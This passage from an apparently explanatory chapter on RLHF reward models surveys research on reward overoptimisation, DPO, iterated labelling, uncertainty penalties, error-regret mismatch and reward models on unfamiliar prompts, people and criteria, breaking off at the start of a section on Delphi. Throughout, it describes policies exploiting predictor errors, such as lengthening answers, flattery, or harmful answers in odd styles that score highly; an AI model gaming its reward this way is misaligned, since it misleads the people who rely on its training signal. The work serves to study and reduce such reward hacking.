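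A direct way to check an AI judge is to count how often it agrees with people on pairs they have already compared. Like a predictor's accuracy, this score should be compared with how often people agree with each other. If two people agree 72% of the time, a judge that matches them 72% of the time agrees with them as often as another labeller would, but it may make mistakes on different pairs. Tests with a known answer, such as Stiennon's swapped roles and shortened summaries, can show where it makes them. Developers can also train one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, and ask people to compare the results. The *Constitutional AI* project trained models on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness to make this comparison.

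A judge's agreement with human labellers cannot reveal a bias they share. Lambert lists several biases in preference data, including preferences for long answers, answers that agree with the user's opinions and answers that begin well. If both the judge and the labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers, the judge's agreement score goes up. To detect this preference for length, developers need pairs in which the shorter answer is better for a reason they have verified independently.

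## Optimising too hard against the predictor (2022 to 2026)

When Stiennon's team trained policies too hard against a frozen predictor, people liked the summaries less while the predicted value kept rising. To find where true value starts to fall and what moves that point, researchers have to measure true value at many stages of training and for many predictors. Human raters are too expensive for this, because neighbouring stages differ only slightly and small differences take many comparisons to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) replaced the raters with a second predictor.

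### A large predictor in the place of people

They chose the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the *gold* predictor and treated its score as an answer's true value. The rest of the experiment resembles ordinary RLHF:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters writes pairs of answers to prompts from the InstructGPT project.
2. The gold predictor labels 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one.
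3. A training routine fits a smaller predictor, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels.
4. The researchers optimise against the smaller predictor and measure the results with the gold predictor.

On their scale, the starting policy's answers have an average true value of 0, and true values have a variance of 1.

They optimised using *best-of-n sampling* and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged policy writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted value. The KL divergence of this procedure from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and can move it much further.

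Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change to the policy, so its square root grows in proportion to the change. Two curves fitted the true value well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly the true value rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Both coefficients depend on the method and the predictor.

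The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain in true value is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the peak is at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers, and the gain is 1.25. Keeping the best of 60,000 would take far more computation and lower the gain to 1.16.

For reinforcement learning, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$. The slope of the curve is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, which is zero when $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1=2.33$.

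| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 (peak) |
| 15 | 225 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |

At a distance of 28, the policy's answers are no better than before training, and beyond that they are worse. For any coefficients, this curve peaks at 37% of the distance at which the gain falls back to zero. The formula can't be exact near a distance of zero, because its slope becomes infinite there.

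Curves that fit existing data well often fail on new data, so the researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt before collecting results for up to 60,000. The formula predicted the later results well. The predicted value kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who watches only that value cannot tell when the actual value peaks.

### Noise, unfamiliar answers and a riddle about holes

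Random errors in the predictor explain why true value rises more slowly than predicted value. Suppose the predicted value is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.5. An answer with a predicted value 3 above average then has an expected true value only 2 above average, because part of its high score is luck. The general factor is

$$\frac{\text{Var(true value)}}{\text{Var(true value)}+\text{Var(noise)}}$$

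Noise of this kind shrinks every gain by the same fraction, but it never turns a gain into a loss.

For the true value to fall, the predictor's errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the labelled answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a predictor that has learned from its labels to prefer longer answers. Beyond some length, longer answers are no longer better, but the policy keeps lengthening its answers until they are much too long. They had seen this happen in other experiments with the same prompts. They expect such failures to account for most of $\beta$, though their experiments do not separate these failures from other causes.

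One prompt in their data is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a predictor with 12 million parameters chose a sponge, which had a predicted value of 0.23 and a true value of 0.48. From 100, it chose a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, with a predicted value of 0.90 and a true value of −0.34. Results for individual questions are erratic, though, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. From 30,000 answers to the same riddle, the predictor chose a pothole, which the gold predictor scored slightly above the sponge.

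### Larger predictors, more labels and the KL penalty

In the reinforcement-learning runs, $\alpha$ was about the same for every predictor size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the predictor grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect. If $\beta$ falls from 0.3 to 0.25 in the example above, the peak moves from $d=10.3$ to $d=20$ and the best true value rises from 3.1 to 5.0. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with predictor size.

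More labels also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for them. Predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the true value, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training because it started out better. Surprisingly, its true value peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and it exploited the predictor no more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

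At a given distance from the starting policy, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher predicted value than runs without one, but no higher true value. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would have done. This agrees with the experience of Bai's team, whose policies improved with almost no penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more widely, developers who use the penalty still have to find the right distance, and they can't use the predicted value to find it.

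KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. On a plot of true value against predicted value, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true value.

All these labels were simulated, so the curves are limited evidence about people. The gold predictor and the smaller ones are language models of the same family and may share errors that human labels would expose. The gold predictor's labels are also always consistent, whereas Stiennon's labellers disagreed in 28% of cases. Most importantly, its score is the true value by definition, so the simulation contains no measurement bias. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels add another source of overoptimisation, the difference between what people choose and what they intend.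 The coefficients may not carry over to people, but the shape of the curve probably does, since Stiennon's team found a similar rise and fall with human judges.

### Training on comparisons without a separate predictor

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate predictor and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It relies on the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, $\pi\propto\rho\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Solving it for the predicted value gives

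$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}+c(x)$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty, $\rho$ is the starting model and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two answers' values, so $c(x)$ cancels out. The policy therefore contains an *implicit* predictor, which values an answer by how much more likely the answer has become since training began.

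Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The difference between their implicit values is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, so the model predicts a 53% chance that a person prefers A. If the person chooses A, the error is 0.47, and the correction makes A more likely and B less likely. The prediction error now changes the policy directly, without reinforcement learning.

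In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation still occurs when there is no separate predictor to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with other functions. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method, and GPT-4 judged how often the resulting summaries were better than the ones in the dataset.

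Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. Under a weak penalty, most models peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models began to get worse almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

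Among models of the same size, those whose implicit predictor ranked the labelled pairs more accurately did not write better summaries, so this accuracy was little help in choosing a good model. A predictor can have a small average error on labelled answers and still lead to a large regret, because the policy can write answers that nobody has labelled.

Length was one of the features the models exploited. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone explained more of the variation in the implicit values in smaller models and in models kept close to their starting points. They suspect that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on the simplest feature that fits the comparisons. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length cannot have been the only problem.

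The comparisons do not determine how much probability a model gives to answers nobody compared. For example, a starting model might give three possible answers the same probability. One person prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third with anything. DPO's loss is as low as possible whenever the first two answers are equally likely, so probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% fit the labels as well as 5%, 5% and 90%. In a small artificial task with a single labelled comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both labelled sequences became less likely.

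### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer. In their theoretical model, the true values of all possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of these answers suitable. After training on $M$ comparisons, a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can improve on the starting policy by no more than

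$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The formula follows from the fact that the best of $m$ independent draws from a bell curve is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. The improvement therefore depends on how many answers the policy can effectively choose between. A policy that moves $K$ nats can pick the best of roughly $e^K$ answers, as in best-of-n sampling. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the labels contain no information about the others. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2pM$ determines the largest possible gain.

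If 1% of answers suit a given prompt, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, 100,000 allow 3.9 and a million allow 4.5. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit only slightly and justify only about $\log 10=2.3$ nats more optimisation. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy.

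To test the prediction, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold predictor to label pairs of answers, and trained predictors with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. For each predictor, they found the highest true value that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest predictor, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

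This is strong evidence that additional labels bring rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the square root. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest predictor, and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, and each fit used only ten trained predictors. The square root fit better in tests with the larger predictors and noiseless labels.

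The new law adds to Gao's curves by explaining why the best possible gain at first grows in proportion to $d$, and by relating the height of the peak to the number of labels. It doesn't describe the fall after the peak, because the predictor in the proof gives each answer the best estimate that the labels allow. That predictor's average prediction for a policy's answers is correct, so more optimisation never does harm, whereas real predictors can be confidently wrong about unlabelled answers.

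The recommendation of 2.3 additional nats may not apply to reinforcement learning either, because it uses KL divergence much less efficiently than best-of-n sampling does. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. They tested only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers that approximates the ideal KL-penalised policy. They list policy training and human preferences as future work.

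### New labels in every round

If predictors fail on answers far from their labels, the obvious remedy is to label the new policy's answers and retrain. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. Suppose a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new predictor for each step and the same coefficients every time. The final true value is

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

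With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.3$ and $d=10.3$, the formula gives a value of 3.1 for one round and 7.4 for four. Splitting the distance into two rounds adds 2.1, a third round adds 1.3 and a fourth adds 0.9. The formula also implies that the value grows without limit as rounds are added, so it must fail when the steps become very small.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with simulated labels. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold predictor labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. The predictors trained on these labels had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. They ran nearly every version eight times with different random seeds. By the last round, the gap between predicted and true value had narrowed, and the true value was higher than after one round. The improvements became small after the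 third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Three design choices affected the results:

- *Which labels to use.* Training each new predictor on the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest labels, or a sample of constant size from all rounds, was less effective.
- *Which predictors to use.* Averaging the predictors from all rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest one. With the larger predictors, averaging them or taking the lowest of their predictions came close to the results of pooling the labels.
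- *Where the policy starts.* Returning to the original policy at the start of every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round had often been overoptimised already, and many never recovered.

Pooling helped partly because it provided more labels: by the fourth round, the pooled predictor had four times as many as the others. But fresh labels also helped without a larger total, since predictors that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons still prevented the first-round collapse, in which the true value turned negative above about 200 nats. Bai's experiment with equal amounts of human data also suggests that the benefit of fresh labels isn't only due to quantity.

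Pooling and restarting probably work well together. A restarted policy passes through ordinary answers before it reaches unusual ones, and the pooled labels cover the whole path. McKinney's robots failed in a similar situation, apparently because their predictors had too few labels from the early stages.

Continuing from the previous policy gave the worst results, even though it is closer to what Gao's formula describes. The formula assumes that each round ends after a short step. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, each round trained the policy for 6,000 steps, often well past the peak, and the next round started from the damaged policy. By then the policy's answers varied little, so training had few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies' weights led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had gone furthest wrong did not recover.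 Developers who want to keep the progress of earlier rounds therefore have to stop each round early.

### Updating the predictor without new labels

Labelling takes time, so a predictor that could adapt without it would be valuable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes *R2M*, a method that updates the predictor after every training step without new human labels. The predictor receives the text of an answer and the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers that the policy's network computes internally while processing that answer. The researchers had noticed that in the deeper layers of the network, the hidden states of two answers with the same preference label were more alike than those of answers with different labels.

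At every step, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the predictor scores them. The system treats the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, and updates the predictor with the Bradley-Terry loss. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores within a group, which tend to shrink late in training. The updates change only the final scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states, so they take little compute.

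This procedure uses the predictor's own ranking as its reference. Each update widens the gap between the winner's score and the loser's, even when the ranking is wrong. Any improvement must therefore come from information in the hidden states.

The table shows results for a policy with 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. All versions use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy won 22.6% of comparisons.

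| Predictor during policy training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2% | 28.4% |
| Trained on more comparisons beforehand, then frozen | 32.2% | 30.5% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.8% | 31.0% |
| Hidden states, no updates | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Random noise in place of hidden states | 26.4% | 25.4% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 34.5% |

Neither the updates nor the hidden states helped much alone. On a separate test set of comparisons, the accuracy of R2M's predictor rose from 69.2% before training to 78.6% afterwards, compared with 72.3% for the frozen predictor. This rise is the best evidence that R2M's predictor learned something real, because the test labels did not come from its own rankings. However, the labels in this test set, UltraFeedback, also come from an AI system, so the results show better agreement with AI judges. It is uncertain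 whether people would notice the improvement. Final win rates are also only indirect evidence about overoptimisation, which is easier to detect by tracking the true value throughout training.

R2M is unlikely to correct a bias in the original labels. If the predictor overvalues flattery, flattering answers will often rank highest in their groups, and each update will reinforce the mistake.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

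A more cautious approach is to leave the predictor unchanged but rely on it less for unfamiliar answers. Developers can train an ensemble of predictors and subtract a penalty from the reward when its members disagree, which is more likely where labels are scarce. But this requires keeping several large networks in memory while the policy trains. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, a 2024 conference paper by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, estimates the uncertainty from a single predictor instead.

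The last step of such a predictor is a weighted sum, like Adaline's, of a list of features $e$ that the rest of the network computes. The uncertainty of a prediction is

$$U=b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over all the labelled answers, $\lambda$ is a small constant, $I$ is the identity matrix and $b$ sets the scale. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda=1$, and all 99 labelled answers have the features (1, 0). Then $M$ has the entries 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new answer with the features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of $0.1b$. For an answer with the features (0, 1), which resembles nothing in the data, it is $b$, ten times as large.

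Subtracting this uncertainty from every answer's predicted value would be too pessimistic. Suppose the weight of one feature could be 0.5 higher or lower than estimated, and the policy writes two answers equally often, one where the feature is +1 and one where it is −1. Penalising each answer separately subtracts 0.5 from both. But any change in the weight that lowers the value of one answer raises the value of the other by the same amount, so the uncertainty in the weight doesn't affect the average over the policy's answers.

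The method, AdvPO, therefore looks for the one set of weights $w$, within a plausible distance of the estimated weights $\hat w$, that makes the policy look worst overall:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\|w-\hat w\|_M\le b}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w\cdot e(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y_{\text{ref}}}[w\cdot e(x,y_{\text{ref}})]-\beta\,\text{KL}$$

The middle term compares the policy with a set of acceptable reference answers, such as ones that people preferred. It rewards the policy for moving toward these answers and keeps the method from becoming too cautious.

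The researchers first tested the method with simulated labels, using a 13-billion-parameter gold predictor and a predictor and policy with 7 billion parameters each. Under standard reinforcement learning, the true value began to fall while the predicted value rose, and the estimated uncertainty generally grew with the gap between them. Disagreement within an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter predictors was a much weaker guide to the gap, and for summaries it was slightly lower where the gap was larger. With AdvPO, the policy stayed close to its starting point and kept a high true value.

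Their second test used predictors trained on real human preferences from Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries. GPT-4's verdicts depended too much on the order of the answers, so the researchers combined them with human labels. For summaries, AdvPO beat standard reinforcement learning in 75% of comparisons and lost 18%. For dialogues, it won 31% and lost 20%, and the rest were ties.

Much of the advantage on summaries came from the reference answers. When the standard algorithm also received them, AdvPO's lead shrank to 55% against 39%. AdvPO also beat a version of itself without reference answers by 74% to 17%. A simpler method subtracts the uncertainty from each answer's reward and uses no reference answers, so its results better show the effect of the penalty alone. It beat standard reinforcement learning by 50% to 30% on summaries and by 33.5% to 27% on dialogues. The penalty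 therefore also helped with predictors trained on human labels, but by much less than the headline result suggests.

An uncertainty penalty works only against errors caused by a lack of labels. Suppose people have rated thousands of flattering answers, each 0.2 too high. With that many labels, the estimated uncertainty for flattering answers is close to zero, so the policy still gets almost all of the extra 0.2 after the penalty.

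## Predictors in situations they were not trained on (2022 to 2026)

A predictor can have a small error on a test set of labelled answers and still mislead a policy, because the answers with the highest scores may be rare in the data or missing from it.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked how small the test error has to be before a developer can trust the resulting policy. They proved that if the training data covers every possible action, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed error, however small, some realistic datasets allow high regret. They call the combination of small error and high regret an *error-regret mismatch*.

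### A rare answer with a wrong score

Suppose one possible answer to a prompt makes up 0.1% of the training data and is worth −10, but the predictor scores it +10. All the other answers are worth 5, and the predictor scores them correctly. The mean absolute error is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, which looks negligible on a scale that runs from −10 to 5. Testing the predictor on random pairs of answers would hardly reveal the mistake either. Only about 0.2% of the pairs contain the bad answer, so accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points.

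A policy that always picks the answer with the highest predicted value gives the bad answer every time, for a regret of 15 points, the largest possible. Weaker optimisation can hide the problem. In best-of-n sampling, the bad answer appears 1% of the time among 10 candidates and 63% among 1,000.

A short argument shows how small the error has to be. If the predictor ranks a bad answer above the best one, it has overrated the bad answer, underrated the best one, or both. These two errors add up to at least the difference between the answers' true values. Each error counts towards the mean in proportion to the answer's share of the data, so if the rarest answer has the share $p_{\min}$,

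$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\text{mean absolute error}}{p_{\min}}$$

In the example, this limit is 0.02/0.001 = 20 points, which gives no useful guarantee because the policy can lose at most 15. A mean error of 0.001 would limit the regret to 1 point.

Fluri and colleagues proved a version that also covers agents that take many actions in a row. The regret stays below a fraction $L$ of the largest possible regret if

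$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}\,J}{\text{range}\,R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the mean absolute error divided by the range of the true reward $R$, $D(s,a)$ is the share of the data in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $J$ is a policy's total discounted reward. The guarantee could hold for errors at most √2 times larger than this.

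The condition is impractical because it depends on the smallest share in the data. A language model can write an enormous number of answers, most of them extremely unlikely. For an answer with a probability of $e^{-100}$, the simple formula would require a mean error below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to keep the regret under 1 point, and no test could measure an error that small.

To prove the negative result, Fluri and colleagues take a policy with high regret whose actions make up only a tiny share of the data. They construct a predictor that gives these actions a very high reward and matches the true reward everywhere else. Because the actions are so rare, the mean error stays below the limit, yet the bad policy has the highest predicted reward.

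In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers in plain English, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A predictor could therefore give harmful answers in that style a high score with almost no effect on its test error.

Harmful answers can also come in many styles. If 100 styles have no answers in common, at least one of them makes up 1% or less of any dataset. So a developer who accepts an average error of 1% of the reward's range cannot rule out a mismatch by choosing the data more carefully.

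These results assume that there is a single true reward function, that the developer knows the predictor's average error over the whole training distribution, and that the policy maximises the predicted reward perfectly. The most important assumption is the definition of safety, under which a dataset is safe only if every predictor within the error limit leads to low regret. One contrived predictor can therefore make a dataset unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that predictor.

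A real predictor that has learned to give bomb instructions low scores in several languages may well do the same when they appear in unfamiliar styles. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses. The results are stronger evidence about testing, because they show that a low average error is not enough to certify a policy.

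### What a KL penalty changes

Most language model developers have limited how freely the policy can choose among answers. Suppose the policy in the example starts by giving the bad answer 0.1% of the time. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta=2$ gives it 1.2% of the time, and with $\beta=0.5$ this rises to 96%. Both policies are worse than the one before training.

A rarer answer needs a higher score to overcome the penalty. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 0.1% needs a predicted value of 11.9 to take up half of the policy's output, and one that starts at one in a million needs 18.8. If both are worth −10, the predictor's error has to be 21.9 points on the first answer and 28.8 on the second, but the second error contributes only about 1/760 as much to the mean error. A mistake large enough to overcome the penalty is therefore harder to detect in the average when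 the answer is rarer.

Fluri and colleagues prove a corresponding result for standard RLHF. Even with a KL penalty, regret can be high if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. They expect language models to meet this condition because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

They also show that penalised training produces a policy with less regret than the starting policy if the data cover every action, the starting policy leaves room for improvement under the penalty, and the predictor's error is small enough. If the starting policy is poor, the trained policy could still be poor.

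### New prompts and subjects

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe training NVIDIA's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often caused policy training to become unstable, and sometimes to collapse, because the rewards were inaccurate or misleading.

To address this, they trained the policy only on prompts from the reward model's own dataset, which contained 82,000 comparisons. They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check answers more reliably than a reward model can. In early experiments, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the policy's performance on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by 2%. Using familiar prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because the policy's answers to them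 still change during training.

Wang and colleagues also compared reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. On RewardBench, a standard collection of labelled comparisons, the smallest was 92.0% accurate and the largest 95.2%. The models differed much more when used to train policies. Even with a KL penalty, a policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model reached its best result after 350 steps, and then training collapsed. The researchers extended this to 950 steps by averaging the training loss over whole answers and limiting rewards to between −1 and 1. With the 72-billion-parameter model, a different policy trained stably for about 800 steps without these measures or a KL penalty.

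The smaller reward models' scores depended more on an answer's style, including its length, than on its overall quality. When the researchers trained the same policy with each reward model, the largest produced an AIME 2025 score around 3% higher than the smallest, but programming results differed little. The reward model with the best RewardBench score did not always produce the best policy. This fits the theory, because RewardBench measures errors on a fixed set of answers, while training pushes a policy toward the reward model's errors on other answers.

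Some errors on unfamiliar answers are harmless or even useful. When a policy ran out of space while reasoning, the reward model received an unfinished text, a kind absent from its training data. It usually gave such texts low scores, which discouraged the policy from reasoning for too long. If it had wrongly given them high scores, the policy could have learned to leave its answers unfinished.

The report is good evidence that larger reward models help in practice. Its finding about unfamiliar prompts is a lesson learned during development and doesn't show how unfamiliar a prompt has to be before training fails.

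### New people

A familiar prompt can come from a person who wants a different answer. A lawyer who asks what armed robbery is may want a precise legal definition, while a teenager may want an informal explanation. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether reward models adjust their scores for such differences.

The test started with existing prompts about everyday questions, writing, reasoning and safety. For each of 1,097 prompts, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical difficulty, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four versions of the prompt that were more specific, so that each version suited a different answer best. Two paraphrases of each version tested whether the wording affected the result. For every prompt, the reward model had to give its highest score to the matching answer.

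The best of the 24 reward models chose the right answer from four options in 49.27% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models compared the right answer with a single alternative, where guessing would succeed half the time, the best accuracy was 69.97%. Choosing among four answers is harder because the right one has to win three comparisons. If these were independent, a 70% chance of winning each would give a 34% chance of winning all three. The actual figure is higher because an answer that wins one comparison is more likely to win the others.

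Policies trained with DPO, used as implicit predictors, did worst among the trained scorers. Two of them chose the right answer 30% and 31% of the time. A separate reward model from the Tulu 3 family, which includes one of these two policies, scored 39%. A general language model that rated each answer separately scored 20%, which is worse than guessing. It probably gave several answers the same rating, which the benchmark counts as a mistake.

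RMGAP provides only indirect evidence about new people, because language models wrote the preferences into the prompts. A small group of reviewers might also disagree with some of the intended choices, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The benchmark is easier than ordinary use in one respect, because each prompt gives clues about what the person wants, while an ordinary user might simply ask what armed robbery is without giving any.

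### New criteria

People can also judge the same answers by different standards. One group of labellers may consider a detailed answer helpful, while another considers it too long. A predictor trained on the first group's labels can predict that group's judgments accurately but get the second group's wrong.

Wang and colleagues saw such a conflict when they tested whether their models followed strict instructions, such as a word limit. Training with the reward model lowered one 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 66% to 46%, partly because the qualities people prefer can conflict with exact instructions. Later training, in which a program checked whether the model had followed the instructions, helped raise the score to 84%. But when the researchers rewarded only passing the program's checks, the answers got worse in other ways. For example, a badly written summary earned the full reward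 if it stayed within the word limit.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested how well predictors transfer between datasets with similar goals. Their study concerns *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. Researchers use it to imitate a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The procedure has four steps:

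1. The researchers divide a dataset of comparisons into two halves.
2. A small "teacher" predictor learns from the original labels in one half.
3. The teacher labels the other half, and a larger "student" predictor learns from the teacher's labels.
4. The researchers test both on new comparisons from the same dataset and on datasets that neither has seen.

They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The teachers had between 1 and 2 billion parameters and the students 8 billion.

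A student's gain over its teacher on the dataset it was trained on was a poor guide to its gain on others. A Llama student trained on the helpfulness dataset UltraFeedback beat its teacher by 1.7 percentage points on that dataset, by 5.8 on HelpSteer3, and by only 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Most students still beat their teachers on new datasets, so the gains usually transferred, but unevenly.

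Le and colleagues suspected that students lost useful knowledge from pretraining while they adapted to one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, therefore adds a penalty to the predictor's training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{preference}}+\lambda\,\frac{\lVert h-h_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{d}$$

The vector $h$ holds the $d$ numbers that the student network uses to represent a token in an answer, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the token's representation in a frozen copy of the network from before training. The full method averages this distance over all the tokens in both answers. The penalty resembles the KL penalty on a policy, but it limits changes to the predictor's internal representations.

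ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods. It raised the Llama student's lead on Anthropic's comparisons from 0.6 to 4.4 points. A Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 0.3 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.7 points on UltraFeedback, but was 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic's comparisons.

On unfamiliar datasets, students given ordinary weak-to-strong training fell an average of 6.4 points short of the best result available with original labels. Only about 1.2 points of this gap came from the teacher's mistakes. The other 5.2 points remained even when the student learned from the original labels of its own dataset. ANCHOR reduced the part caused by the teacher's mistakes to 0.2 points and left the rest unchanged.

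Le and colleagues cannot attribute the remaining gap to different criteria alone, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, styles of answer and sources of labels. A clearer test would have two groups label the same answers under different instructions.

### Delphi and moral verdicts

*Delphi*, a language model with 11 billion parameters, has all these difficulties. A user types a short description of an act, and Delphi predicts how people would judge it. In an example from the first report on the system, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Other researchers later used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games towards socially acceptable behaviour.

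The training data contained 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday situations with rules of thumb about how to behave. Many of the situations in the datasets came from Reddit, and most of the paid workers who judged them were educated white Americans.

Delphi matched the workers' labels on 92.8% of new examples from the same data, compared with 60.2% for the general language model GPT-3. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 82.8% for GPT-3 with some labelled examples in its prompt, and 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. Delphi had a large advantage because it had learned from the same kinds of situations and the same population of workers. Its score shows how well a specialised predictor can match familiar labels,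 but is weaker evidence about moral questions in general.

Small changes to a case could produce poor verdicts:

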